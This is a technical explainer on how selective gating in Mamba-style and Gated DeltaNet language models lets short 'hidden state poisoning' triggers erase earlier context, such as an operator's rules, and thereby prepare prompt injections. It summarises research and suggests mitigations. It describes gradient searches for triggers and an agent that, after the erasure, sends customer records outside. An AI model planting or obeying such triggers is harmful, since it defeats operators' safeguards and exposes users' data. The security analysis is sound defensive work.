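# Security risks of input-dependent gating in sequence models

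## How input-dependent gates decide what a model remembers

A sequence model reads its input piece by piece and produces outputs that depend on what came earlier. In language models, these pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The two dominant designs differ in how they carry earlier information forward. A recurrent model uses a hidden state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at every token. A Transformer uses attention, which keeps a separate record of each token and makes all the earlier records available when the model processes a new token.

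In many newer recurrent models, including Mamba, a learned function called a gate uses the incoming token to determine how much of the hidden state to keep at each update. Researchers call this input-dependent, or selective, gating. It has made recurrent models far better at language, but it also creates a security risk. Models often process text that their users did not write, such as web pages and emails, and whoever wrote that text can influence what the model forgets.

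### A memory of fixed size

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), which introduced the architecture of that name, treats sequence modelling as a problem of compressing context. Attention leaves its context uncompressed. It stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token it has read, so its cache grows with the text. To process a new token, the layer compares a query vector with every stored key, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. The number of comparisons over a text of T tokens therefore grows with T². A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size state, so its memory use and its work per token stay constant, but it can only use what that state still holds about earlier tokens.

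In an attention layer, a hostile passage planted in the text can draw weight away from an earlier token, because the weights have to sum to one. But it can't remove that token's key and value from the cache, so a later query that matches the key well can still retrieve the value. A recurrent layer keeps no such per-token record. Once its updates have shrunk a piece of information to almost nothing, the layer can't recover it unless the text repeats it.

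Recurrent networks have used gates to manage this since the 1990s. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the memory c_t after token t is

c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t u_t

where u_t is the new candidate content, i_t is the input gate and f_t is the forget gate. Both gates come from the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here z is a learned weighted sum of the current input and the network's own previous output. With f_t near 1 the old memory passes through almost intact, and with f_t near 0 it is gone. So the input already had a hand in forgetting decades before Mamba.

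State space models (SSMs) came to deep learning from control theory, and the early ones lacked that input-dependence. An SSM starts from a continuous system, h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t), with output y(t) = C h(t), where x is the input signal and h is the hidden state. The learned matrix A determines how the state evolves without input, B how the input enters the state, and C how the layer reads an output from the state. Running this system on tokens also requires a step size Δ, the length of time each token is treated as occupying.

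In S4, the structured SSM on which Mamba builds, all four parameters stay fixed once training ends. Every token therefore shrinks the old state by the same factors, so a fact from 200 tokens back has decayed by the same amount regardless of what those tokens were. An attacker can still add clutter to the state or push a fact out with a long input, but can't speed up the decay. Fixed parameters also make training fast, because the model can process a whole sequence as one convolution.

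Gu and Dao gave up that advantage because fixed models fail at a simple task called selective copying. The model reads a sequence in which a few tokens to memorise are scattered among filler, then has to reproduce those tokens. If the spacing is constant, a fixed model can solve the task by counting steps. With random spacing, it has to recognise which tokens to store, and a layer that treats every token alike can't do that. S4 reached 18.3% accuracy. Swapping in a selective layer, with the surrounding architecture unchanged, raised accuracy to 97.0%, and the full Mamba architecture reached 99.8%.

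Some models in the same comparison had multiplicative gates that act on each token separately and do not affect the recurrence. These gates helped only partly. H3, one such architecture, scored 57.0% with a fixed S4 layer and 99.7% with a selective one. Changing what the model retains requires a gate on the recurrence itself, and all the attacks discussed here act through that gate.

Selectivity is risky for some of the same reasons it is useful. Gu and Dao count it as a strength that a selective model can reset its state at any time to discard irrelevant history, for instance at the boundary between two unrelated documents packed into one sequence. A model that has learned to clear its memory at the end of a document may well also clear it when someone writes text that looks like an ending.

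### The recurrence in Mamba

For each token t, a Mamba layer computes

h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + B̄_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

with

Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A)

B̄_t = (Δ_t A)^{−1} (Ā_t − I) Δ_t B_t

Δ_t = softplus(Linear(x_t))

The vector x_t represents token t inside the layer. It has D entries, called channels, and each channel has N state numbers, so the layer's hidden state h_t holds D × N numbers. The transition Ā_t sets what fraction of each state number is kept at step t. B̄_t sets how the new input enters the state, C_t maps the state to the output y_t, and I is the identity matrix. "Linear" stands for a learned weighted sum plus a constant. The softplus function, softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z), turns any number into a positive one. Its value is close to 0 when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large. Softplus has no upper limit, so the formula does not limit Δ_t, though some proposals for safer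 gates add a maximum.

A is a diagonal matrix, so the state numbers do not mix with one another. Its entries are negative, so at each step a state number whose entry is a gets multiplied by exp(Δ_t a), a value between 0 and 1 called its retention factor. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) traces a chain of influence in which the choice of token determines Δ_t, Δ_t determines Ā_t, and Ā_t determines the spectral radius ρ, which in Mamba is the largest retention factor. Every link after the choice of token is a smooth function, so someone with the model's weights can use gradients to search for tokens that lower ρ.

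Gu and Dao designed the step size Δ_t to be the main control over what the model remembers. They made B_t and C_t depend on the input as well, but left A fixed, reasoning that varying Δ_t is enough because A affects the recurrence only through the product Δ_t A. They also kept the projection that produces Δ_t small. Its simplest form reduces x_t to a single number and copies that number to every channel, because if the model should ignore a token, every channel should ignore it. The more general form reduces x_t to a few numbers. In both forms, a small number of directions in x_t move the step sizes of a whole layer together.

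Mamba's gate is in one respect easier to steer than the LSTM's, because it does not depend on the layer's own previous output. In the first layer, Δ_t depends only on the current token and the few just before it, which a short convolution mixes in before the recurrence. A token that causes heavy forgetting there will do so regardless of what the model read a page earlier. In deeper layers, x_t already carries context from the layers below, so the same token's effect can vary between documents and is harder for an attacker to predict.

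### One channel, worked through

Consider a channel with a single state number, where A = −1 and B = 1. At each token, the recurrence keeps a share e^{−Δ} of the old state and adds a share 1 − e^{−Δ} of the new input. Suppose an access rule at the start of a prompt has set the state to 1. A filler word with Δ = 0.01 keeps 99% of that value and adds 1% of the new input. A token with Δ = 3 keeps 5% of it and adds 95% of the new input.

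| Step size Δ | Old state kept | New input written | Old state left after ten such tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 95.0% | less than a trillionth |

Since exponents add, the share that survives any run of tokens depends only on the sum of their step sizes. One token at Δ = 3 erases as much of the access rule as 300 filler words at Δ = 0.01, and three tokens at Δ = 3 leave about one part in 8,000. For comparison, Gu and Dao set the constant term so that step sizes are between 0.001 and 0.1 at the start of training. With A = −1, the state's half-life then ranges from about 690 tokens down to about 7.

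A real channel has N state numbers, and by default their entries in A start at −1, −2, −3 and so on, so the same step size makes them decay at different rates. At Δ = 0.01, a state number with the entry −16 keeps 85% of its value per token, while one with the entry −1 keeps 99%. At Δ = 3, the state number with the entry −16 keeps almost nothing.

The amount written depends on how B̄_t is computed. The formula above is exact, but *LAMB* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simpler B̄_t = Δ_t B_t. The two agree closely for small steps. At Δ = 3, the simpler rule writes three times the input instead of 95% of it, so a token with a large step size would clear the channel and then write far more to it than under the exact rule.

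With A = −1, the step size turns out to be an old-fashioned forget gate under another name:

exp(−softplus(z)) = exp(−ln(1 + e^z)) = 1/(1 + e^z) = 1 − σ(z)

Writing g_t for σ(z_t), where z_t is the output of the linear projection, the update becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t

Gu and Dao prove this for the case N = 1, A = −1, B = 1. The factor 1 − g_t acts as the LSTM's forget gate and g_t as its input gate, except that here the two must sum to one. For a state number whose entry in A is some other negative number a, the retention factor is (1 − g_t) raised to the power |a|. Raising Δ from 0.01 to 3 corresponds to raising z from about −4.6 to about 2.9.

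The recurrence also allows an exact comparison with attention. Ye and colleagues use a formula, from earlier work on Mamba, for the weight that token j carries in the output at a later token i:

α_{i,j} = C_i (Ā_{j+1} Ā_{j+2} ⋯ Ā_i) B̄_j

In Mamba, each token after j, up to and including i, multiplies token j's weight in output i by its own retention factors. A single factor near zero, from any of these tokens, almost entirely removes that state number's earlier contents from every later output. In attention, the tokens between j and i can reduce j's weight only by taking a share of the total.

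Ye and colleagues also provide good evidence that this works in trained language models as the algebra suggests, though they were studying long documents rather than attacks. Mamba models lose information about early tokens as a text grows past the length they were trained on, because each new token multiplies the old state by a factor below one. Their method, which needs no retraining, scores the tokens of a prompt by importance and sets Δ_t = 0 for the unimportant ones in the channels that hold long-range information, so these tokens leave the state in those channels unchanged.

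Changing only which tokens could update the state raised the average score of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model from 0.27% to 33.96% on RULER, a benchmark built mostly around retrieving items from long texts, at a length of 16,000 tokens. An earlier method, which chose the tokens to skip by the size of Δ_t alone, reached 10.82%, so a good part of the gain comes from choosing the right tokens. The original model was failing almost completely, but the change let it answer questions about text it had been losing. An attacker would instead try to change which tokens update the state so that the model loses text it would otherwise retain.

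### Newer gates, and the products that use them

Mamba-2, the 2024 successor to Mamba, simplifies the transition by dividing the channels into groups called heads and giving each head one retention factor per token. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) writes this factor as a_t, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input.

In Mamba-2, all the state values in a head decay at the same rate, although different heads can decay at different rates. In the original Mamba, state values within a head can decay differently: when a token has a large step size, those with entries in A close to zero retain more than the others.

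Gated DeltaNet changes more. Its state is a matrix S_t that works as a lookup table from keys to values. Dborin (2026), in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*, derives this family of updates step by step, and with a single decay factor per head the rule comes to

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The key k_t is a unit vector, v_t is the value to store under it, α_t is the retention factor and β_t is the strength of the correction. In effect, the layer looks up what the table returns for k_t and replaces a share β_t of it with v_t. When β_t = 1, v_t fully replaces the old entry under k_t, while entries under perpendicular keys are only scaled by α_t. Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives each dimension of the key its own retention factor.

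Text can therefore make such a model forget in two ways. It can push α_t down, which fades everything the head has stored, or it can present keys close to those of a stored fact and overwrite only that fact. The second method seems to require some idea of how the model encodes the fact, but it is also harder to notice.

Most large models with these layers are hybrids, which mix recurrent layers with attention layers. The recurrent layers reduce the computation needed for long inputs, and the attention layers keep exact records of the tokens. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports that Mamba blocks make up seven-eighths of the architecture of Jamba, an early hybrid family with up to 398 billion parameters. Kahawatungu's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* describes an Nvidia model of that name, from August 2026, that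 interleaves Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers and with layers that activate only part of the network for each token. Nvidia designed it for the repetitive work of AI agents, such as calling tools and validating results, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia launches 30B open-weight AI model for agentic tasks*. A model doing this work reads a lot of text from outside sources.

The DeltaNet branch has spread further among the largest open models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, released in February 2026, repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet blocks and one attention block fifteen times (Sci-Tech Today, *Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Drops a 397-Billion-Parameter Bomb on the Open-Weight AI Race*), so 45 of its 60 layers are recurrent. In August, Alibaba followed it with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which combines Gated DeltaNet with sparse attention (PyTorchKR, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 2026, a Korean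 summary of the technical report). *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) presented that model as an early look at the next generation. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November (Deutscher, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*). If Qwen4-Max follows the preview, Alibaba's flagship now uses gated recurrence.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is larger still. According to Kimi's launch post, it has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, and is built partly on Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of the company's earlier Kimi Linear model. By September, customers could use it in a commercial coding-agent platform, as GitLab's *Optimize your team's price-performance with hosted open weight models* (2026) announced.

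In November 2026, the research institute Ai2 released five small base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, 80% of their layers are Gated DeltaNet and 20% are full attention. They are research models rather than products, and their training data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints are public, so they would be convenient for studying attacks on the newer gates.

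Such research is overdue. Le Mercier and colleagues tested Mamba, Mamba-2 and hybrids built from them, and they name other model families as a next step. Their results therefore do not directly cover the Qwen and Kimi models. A product with a gated recurrent layer contains the mechanism that an attack would target, but it is unclear how much the attack would achieve when attention layers can recover information the recurrent layer loses.

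### Who can write to the memory

Le Mercier and colleagues coined the term hidden state poisoning attack (HiSPA) for a short input meant to overwrite what the hidden state holds about earlier text. The string of tokens that carries out the attack is called the trigger. In prompt injection, a related attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, hoping the model will follow them instead of its user's. A HiSPA removes information the model already held rather than adding instructions, and an attacker can use one to prepare for a prompt injection.

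Ordinary use gives an attacker many ways to get text in front of a model. People ask models to summarise documents and web pages they have not read themselves, and agents take in search results, emails and tool output that no one has checked. Le Mercier and colleagues give literature-review assistants as an example, and point out that some authors have already planted prompt injections in scientific papers.

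The attacker's knowledge of the model makes a large difference. Le Mercier and colleagues consider two main scenarios. In the weaker one, the attacker has no access to weights or gradients and writes a trigger in plain language, using prompt injection tricks such as telling the model to ignore what came before or faking the end of a completed task. Any chatbot user could do this. In the stronger one, the attacker has the full weights and can run an automated search for the token strings that do the most damage. This scenario is realistic for Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning because their weights are public. An attacker can work on a private copy of the deployed model for as long as necessary without sending the operator a suspicious query.

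In the simplest case, the model loses a fact, so that something on page 9 causes it to answer a question about page 2 wrongly. Bonetto compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which a system keeps running but can no longer do its job. Le Mercier and colleagues list worse outcomes for agents. A model might drop a constraint from earlier in the conversation, lose the record of who has permission to see what, lose the tags that mark a passage as confidential, or plan its next actions from a state that an attacker has skewed.

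Suppose a company tells its agent never to send customer records to outside addresses, then has it read a supplier's web page. If text on that page erases the rule from the recurrent layers, and the attention layers don't compensate, the agent won't object to a later request to send out a record, even though nobody persuaded it to break the rule. Operators usually put such rules at the start of the prompt, so all the untrusted text comes after them and may erase them.

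So far, this is inferred from the mechanism. Le Mercier and colleagues measured whether models could still retrieve facts from earlier text and whether injected prompts succeeded more often, but they state that they did not measure effects on conversational memory or agentic workflows. The harm also depends on how the operator built the system. An attack benefits the attacker only if the erased text comes before the trigger, the model needs it afterwards, and nothing else supplies it. An operator can weaken the first condition by repeating the rules after each untrusted document, and remove the third by enforcing access rights in ordinary software outside the model.

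## How a short input can overwrite the hidden state

In the earlier single-channel example, three tokens with a large step size removed almost all of an access rule. A real layer has tens of thousands of state numbers, and an attacker has to overwrite enough of them at once. Le Mercier and colleagues argue mathematically that a short trigger can do this, and they report a first check on a trained model. They identify the right mechanism, but the main condition in their argument is so weak that ordinary text also meets it.

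### The argument, step by step

Let h_t be the hidden state after the text that the attacker wants the model to forget. The attacker now adds a trigger of L tokens. After the first of them, the state is

h_{t+1} = Ā_{t+1} h_t + B̄_{t+1} x_{t+1}

and after the next it is

h_{t+2} = Ā_{t+2} Ā_{t+1} h_t + Ā_{t+2} B̄_{t+1} x_{t+1} + B̄_{t+2} x_{t+2}

After L trigger tokens, the hidden state is the sum of two terms. The first is the old state h_t multiplied by all L transitions. The second is the sum of the trigger tokens' contributions, each shrunk by the transitions that follow it. The last token's contribution enters at full size because no transition follows it.

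To limit the old part, suppose the attacker uses only tokens from some set in which no token keeps more than a share ρ of any state number, with ρ below 1. Write ‖h‖ for the norm of the state, meaning its length as a vector. Each trigger token multiplies the norm of the old part by at most ρ, so after L tokens that norm is at most

ρ^L ‖h_t‖

For the new part, let m be the norm of the largest contribution that any single token in the set can make. The attacker puts that token last. The old part is then smaller than the last token's contribution as soon as ρ^L ‖h_t‖ < m. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the length of trigger that is sufficient:

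L > log(‖h_t‖ / m) / (−log ρ)

Suppose each token keeps at most half of the state, so ρ = 0.5, and the old state is 20 times as large as m, the largest new contribution. Then log 20 / log 2 is about 4.3, so five tokens are enough to shrink the old part below m. After four tokens the old part could still be 1.25m, and after five it is at most 0.625m. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of the ratio, this attacker needs only one more token if the old state is twice as large.

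The derivation relies on only one property of Mamba, a limit on how much of the hidden state each transition can keep. Le Mercier and colleagues show that the same steps also work for Mamba-2.

### What the inequality proves

An old part of 0.625 times m is smaller than m but still substantial. Reducing it to 1% of m in the same example would take 11 tokens. The argument also has a small gap, because the other trigger tokens write to the state too, and their contributions could partly cancel the last one. With ρ = 0.5 and five tokens, the first four could together contribute up to 0.94 times m in the opposite direction. An attacker would presumably choose tokens that reinforce one another, so this gap weakens the proof more than the attack.

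A more serious problem is that the condition ρ < 1 doesn't distinguish triggers from ordinary tokens. Retention factors in Mamba are always below 1, so every token shrinks every number in the state. Le Mercier and colleagues call this the default regime in their treatment of Mamba-2. The attacker's set of tokens could therefore be the whole vocabulary, and the theorem also applies to ordinary text such as a recipe or a weather report. If ordinary tokens keep up to 99% of the state, the formula gives 299 tokens for the same ratio of 20.

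A trigger could differ from other inputs in how quickly it overwrites the hidden state. An attack needs tokens whose ρ is far below 1, and the proof assumes that such tokens exist. Whether a trained model has them depends on its learned weights, so only experiments can settle the question.

The bound also depends on the state number that decays most slowly, because ρ bounds the norm of a diagonal matrix, and that norm is the matrix's largest entry in absolute value. Suppose each token halves 99 state numbers and keeps 99% of the hundredth. Then ρ is 0.99 and the formula again gives 299 tokens, although five tokens would cut the other 99 numbers to about 3% of their old values. If the fact that the attacker wants to remove is stored in those 99, the attack works far sooner than the formula suggests.

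Conversely, a trigger could satisfy the inequality while barely changing the few numbers that hold a password. The norm combines all the numbers in the state, so a very large write to one part could be enough.

Le Mercier and colleagues note that an attacker on Mamba-2 must cause strong forgetting in many heads at once, a constraint they say the original Mamba lacks. This seems to overstate how easy the original Mamba is to attack. Each of its channels has its own step size, so the bound takes a maximum over many channels there too. The small projection that produces the step sizes does help an attacker somewhat.

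They also define poisoning as *irreversibly* overwriting a large part of the hidden state, which the recurrence can't do in exact arithmetic. Retention factors approach zero but never reach it, so someone who knew the trigger could subtract the trigger's contribution, divide by the retention factors and recover the old state exactly. For example, five tokens at ρ = 0.5 only scale the old state down to 1/32 of its original size.

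Old information is permanently lost only through noise or finite precision. The 16-bit number format bfloat16, common in language models, rounds away changes smaller than about 0.004 to values near 1. After about eight halvings, an old value of 1 would be so small that rounding would erase it when it was added to a new value near 1. With 32-bit numbers, this would take about 24 halvings.

A model may become unable to use a stored fact well before the trigger has completely erased it from the hidden state. The model's layers read the state through learned weights and have no step that subtracts the trigger's contribution and scales up the rest. Later tokens don't correct the imbalance either, because they multiply the old and new contents of each number in the state by the same factor, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

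*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) describes networks trained to reconstruct the input text from Mamba's hidden states. Running such a network on states from before and after a trigger would be a fairly direct test of how much of the earlier text can still be recovered. On ordinary text, the reconstructions lost substantially more information about mathematical tokens, the names of organisations and non-standard English dialects. The hidden state might therefore retain a rule that names a particular company poorly even without an attack.

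### The check on Mamba's first block

Le Mercier and colleagues tested this idea in the first block of a trained Mamba model by comparing the hidden state after a text plus a trigger with the hidden state after the trigger alone. If the trigger has overwritten the text, the two states should look the same. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

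They ran 100 automated searches for six-token strings that would maximize this similarity. The best string reached 0.997, and the ten best all scored above 0.995. From the second token on, the remaining mismatch shrank roughly exponentially, as expected from the ρ^L bound. The strings were mostly nonsense.

A cosine of 0.997 corresponds to an angle of about 4.4 degrees. The sine of that angle is

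√(1 − 0.997²) ≈ 0.077

so a component of about 8% of the state's length still points away from the trigger-only state. The two inputs differ only in the earlier text, so this component must come from that text. Spread over tens of thousands of numbers, 8% may be useless to the model, but concentrated in a few of them it could be enough to preserve a short fact.

Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it doesn't distinguish erasing the old state from adding a very large new input. If the old state has length 1 and the trigger adds a much longer vector perpendicular to it, the similarity between the old and new states falls close to 0, even though the old state has not been erased.

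| | Old part after the trigger | New part | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger erases the old state | 0.077 | 1 | 0.997 |
| The trigger writes a large input and erases nothing | 1 | 13 | 0.997 |

A trigger that erases the layer's state and one that adds a large input to it would get the same score, but only the first makes the layer forget anything. The large input could still do damage by outweighing the old contents when the layer reads its state. As a defence, a limit on forgetting would stop only the erasing trigger.

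Subtracting the two states would separate these cases. In the first block, this cancels the trigger's contributions, except for a small effect where the short convolution mixes the end of the text with the start of the trigger. The remainder is the part of the old state that survived, and its length can be compared with the length before the trigger. Repeating the test with ordinary six-token phrases would show how unusual the triggers are.

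Even very high similarity in the first block did not reliably predict damage. In a later, more intensive search, every run raised the similarity above 0.998, yet most of the resulting strings harmed retrieval less than triggers written in plain language did. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that filling the first block's state is necessary for an effective attack but not sufficient. The experiment clearly supports the claim that it is not sufficient, but establishing that it is necessary would require showing that strings which leave the first block mostly intact do little harm.

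### Why the latest text has an advantage

The overwriting argument concerns what a chosen trigger can do. A related theorem covers any text at all and concerns position. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, measure the influence of token s on a later output t by the derivative |∂y_t/∂x_s|, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the token. For a single SSM layer, they prove that

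|∂y_t/∂x_s| ≤ C e^{−κ(t−s)}, with κ = log(1/A_max)

Here A_max is the largest retention factor at any step, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the two positions. The theorem assumes bounded inputs, parameters that vary smoothly with the input, and a diagonal transition with entries between 0 and 1. Mamba satisfies all three conditions. Since e^{−κ} equals A_max, each extra token between the two positions multiplies the upper bound on influence by A_max.

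The proof unrolls the recurrence. A token at step s can affect the output at step t through what it writes to the state and through its gate, which rescales everything already there. Both effects then pass through t − s transitions, each of which multiplies them by at most A_max. A trigger exploits the gate's effect, and the proof bounds that effect, so the theorem also covers tokens chosen by an attacker.

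This upper limit can be loose. The constant C includes a term proportional to A_max/(1 − A_max), which is 999 when A_max is 0.999. At that value the limit also falls slowly, by 63% over 1,000 tokens.

Measurements suggest that the decay does occur in trained models. Wang and colleagues plotted the logarithm of influence against distance for Mamba models of several sizes and found roughly straight lines, which indicate exponential decay. The pattern was present before training and persisted throughout it. In Pythia, a family of Transformers, tokens at the beginning and end of the text had more influence than those in the middle.

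In another experiment, models were asked about a false statement, such as a wrong capital for France, hidden in a long document. Mamba-Codestral-7B was more accurate when the statement was near the end of the document than when it was near the beginning, while the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a Transformer, stayed stable across positions.

Recency bias helps an attacker who controls the latest text, because by the time the model answers, rules at the start of the prompt have decayed with every token since. Wang and colleagues infer that SSM-based language models are especially vulnerable to instructions appended at the end of the input, and that fine-tuning may not fix this because the bias exists regardless of the weights. Their own attacks were on image classifiers, so the claim about language models is an extrapolation.

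The point about fine-tuning also seems too strong. The decay is exponential for any weights, but its rate depends on them. Wang and colleagues themselves say that selection can push A_max closer to 1, which would make the decay much slower.

Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, make this precise. They show that the sensitivity of a state number to an earlier token j decays as

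exp(−λ(Δ_{j+1} + Δ_{j+2} + ⋯ + Δ_t))

where −λ is that state number's entry in A. Distance therefore matters only because more tokens usually mean a larger sum of step sizes. If the sum stays bounded as the text grows, the influence never fades to zero. Huang and colleagues describe this as freezing time.

In one test, a small selective model had to remember the fifth token in sequences of 50. It scored 100% when information about each token's position was added to the input, and 8% without it. The layer can therefore protect a memory when its gate has a usable signal for what to keep.

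In a language model, softplus keeps the step size above zero, so the hidden state always decays, though it can decay very slowly. With A = −1 and a step size of 0.000045, a number in the state still has 64% of its original value after 10,000 tokens. One more token with a step size of 3 reduces that to 3%. Such a long memory lasts only if the step size stays small for every later token, and an attacker may supply those tokens.

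Recall also varies with position in ways a simple decay curve doesn't capture. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that items near the end of a sequence were consistently easier to recall than those in the middle, and its title also refers to a primacy effect, an advantage for the earliest items. Adding distracting tokens lowered accuracy at every position, with the largest drop for recent items. These tokens were not optimised for an attack, so filler alone can produce some of the same effect as a trigger.

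A user's question or more documents may follow the attacker's text. Any instructions planted in that text then fade with distance like any other input, but the forgetting it caused persists, because the trigger's small retention factors remain in the product that multiplies everything before the trigger.

### How long a memory can last

The same arithmetic gives a simple estimate of how far back a layer can remember. Suppose a state number keeps a share ρ of its contents at each token, and that its contents become useless once less than a share ε remains. After H tokens the remaining share is ρ^H. Setting ρ^H = ε and solving for H gives the memory horizon:

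H = log(1/ε) / log(1/ρ)

Setting ε = m/‖h_t‖ turns this into the formula for trigger length. A trigger therefore overwrites the state through the same process as natural forgetting, but at a different speed.

| Share kept per token (ρ) | Tokens until less than 5% remains | Tokens until less than 1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

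When ρ is close to 1, log(1/ρ) is almost equal to 1 − ρ, so the horizon is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − ρ). A small drop in ρ, from 0.999 to 0.99, shortens the horizon tenfold. An attacker who can lengthen the input might therefore add a few thousand words that each cause slightly more forgetting than usual, rather than a short string that causes a lot.

The damage a trigger does also depends on how much information is left to erase. In a channel that normally keeps 99% of its state per token, a fact from 2,000 tokens back is almost entirely gone, so five trigger tokens at ρ = 0.5 make no practical difference. In a channel that normally keeps 99.9%, the same fact would still have 14% of its strength, and the trigger would cut that to 0.4%.

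If ρ is the largest retention factor in a layer, H is an upper limit, and most of the layer's contents will fade sooner. The value of ε is a guess at the faintest signal the model can still use. A model can also retain information beyond the horizon of any one layer, because one layer can pass it to the next, which can store it afresh. Wang and colleagues found that deeper Mamba models made better use of longer contexts, although the gains levelled off and then reversed in the deepest ones. A trigger that clears the first block may therefore fail to remove a fact that deeper blocks have already stored, unless it clears those blocks too.

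## What stability proofs and robustness certificates guarantee

A trigger works because the recurrence shrinks whatever the hidden state already holds. Control engineers call a system with this shrinkage stable, and they usually want it because it also makes noise and bad starting values die out. Several papers prove that Mamba or another gated network is stable. For attacks on memory, such a proof is closer to evidence of vulnerability than of security, because a model that loses disturbances quickly also loses stored facts quickly.

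### The guarantees in plain words

Most of these guarantees compare a model's clean run on the original input with the same model's perturbed run on a changed version of that input.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 10, moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.1.

A certified radius is a distance from a given input within which no change to that input can alter the model's answer. Suppose a classifier's top class leads the runner-up by 2 points and each score has a Lipschitz constant of 10. A perturbation of size r can lower the top score by at most 10r and raise the runner-up's by at most 10r, so the answer can't change while 20r is below 2, which gives a certified radius of 0.1.

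The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which a tiny difference between two runs grows or shrinks over a very long input. With an exponent of 0.1, the difference grows by about 10.5% per step, and with −0.1, it shrinks by about 9.5%.

Input-to-state stability (ISS) limits the size of the state:

‖h_t‖ ≤ β(‖h_0‖, t) + γ(largest input so far)

The function β fades to zero as t grows, and γ is zero for a zero input and grows with the input. A model with this property can't blow up on moderate inputs, but two runs on nearly identical inputs could still end up far apart. Incremental ISS rules that out by limiting the gap between the runs:

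‖h′_t − h_t‖ ≤ β(‖h′_0 − h_0‖, t) + γ(largest change in the input so far)

*Recurrent Neural Network-based Internal Model Control design for stable nonlinear systems* (2021) gives this definition for gated networks and summarizes it as meaning that closer inputs produce closer state trajectories. The first term on the right also affects memory, because if two runs start from different states and then read the same text, the difference between them must fade to zero.

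### What a changed input does to a gated layer

Take a single state number. In a fixed recurrence, every token keeps the same share a of the old state and writes b times the input. Subtracting the clean run from the perturbed run leaves the error e_t = h′_t − h_t:

e_t = a e_{t−1} + b (x′_t − x_t)

The stored value has cancelled out. Each step shrinks the old error and adds a term that depends only on how much the input changed.

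In a gated recurrence, the share kept is a function a(x_t) of the token. Write w(x_t) for what the token writes. The same subtraction now gives

e_t = a(x′_t) e_{t−1} + [a(x′_t) − a(x_t)] h_{t−1} + [w(x′_t) − w(x_t)]

The middle term is new. It multiplies the change in the gate by what the clean run had stored, so the same change in a token does more damage when the state holds more.

In the channel from the earlier example, raising one token's step size from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the share kept from 99.0% to 90.5%. The middle term is then −0.085 if the state is 1, −0.85 if the state is 10, and zero if the state is empty. Small changes also add up. A perturbation that lowers the retention factor from 0.999 to 0.998 at every token would be hard to see at any single token, but after 1,000 tokens the model keeps 13.5% of a stored value instead of 36.8%.

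The gate itself can't react arbitrarily sharply. With A = −1, the retention factor is 1 − σ(z), where z is the output of the linear projection, and the sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼. The middle term is therefore at most

¼ |z′_t − z_t| |h_{t−1}|

The limit on the slope is higher for entries in A below −1 and lower for entries between −1 and 0, but it is always below 1/e, or about 0.37. But the gate multiplies the state h_{t−1}, and that product has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all states, so a proof must first limit the size of the state.

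### Error bounds for state space models

When the recurrence is fixed, one matrix H turns the whole input sequence into the whole output sequence. Changing the input from x to x′ therefore changes the output by exactly H(x′ − x), and the worst case can be calculated with standard methods.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) derive error bounds for Spacetime, a forecasting model whose matrices A, B and C stay fixed after training. The bounds don't apply to Mamba, because its recurrence depends on the input. For perturbations of length at most 1, they prove that the largest possible forecast error equals σ_max(H), the largest singular value of H, and that the matching singular vector is the best attack. The result assumes one encoder layer, one decoder layer and no nonlinear processing between them.

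H contains powers of the encoder and decoder transitions. If a transition's spectral radius exceeds 1, the error bound can grow exponentially with the length of the input window or of the forecast. Anand and Pappas tested this on a noisy sine wave, and the error rose with both lengths. The input-window test is weak because the encoders had spectral radii between 0.87 and 0.93, so encoder instability can't explain the rise with window length. They advise keeping the transitions stable, which is sensible for a forecaster with fixed weights, where the danger is a growing error.

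Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, set out to cover both fixed and input-dependent models. They treat the perturbation as random, with the same mean μ at every position and a mean square of at most M. The expected squared output error then lies between two limits:

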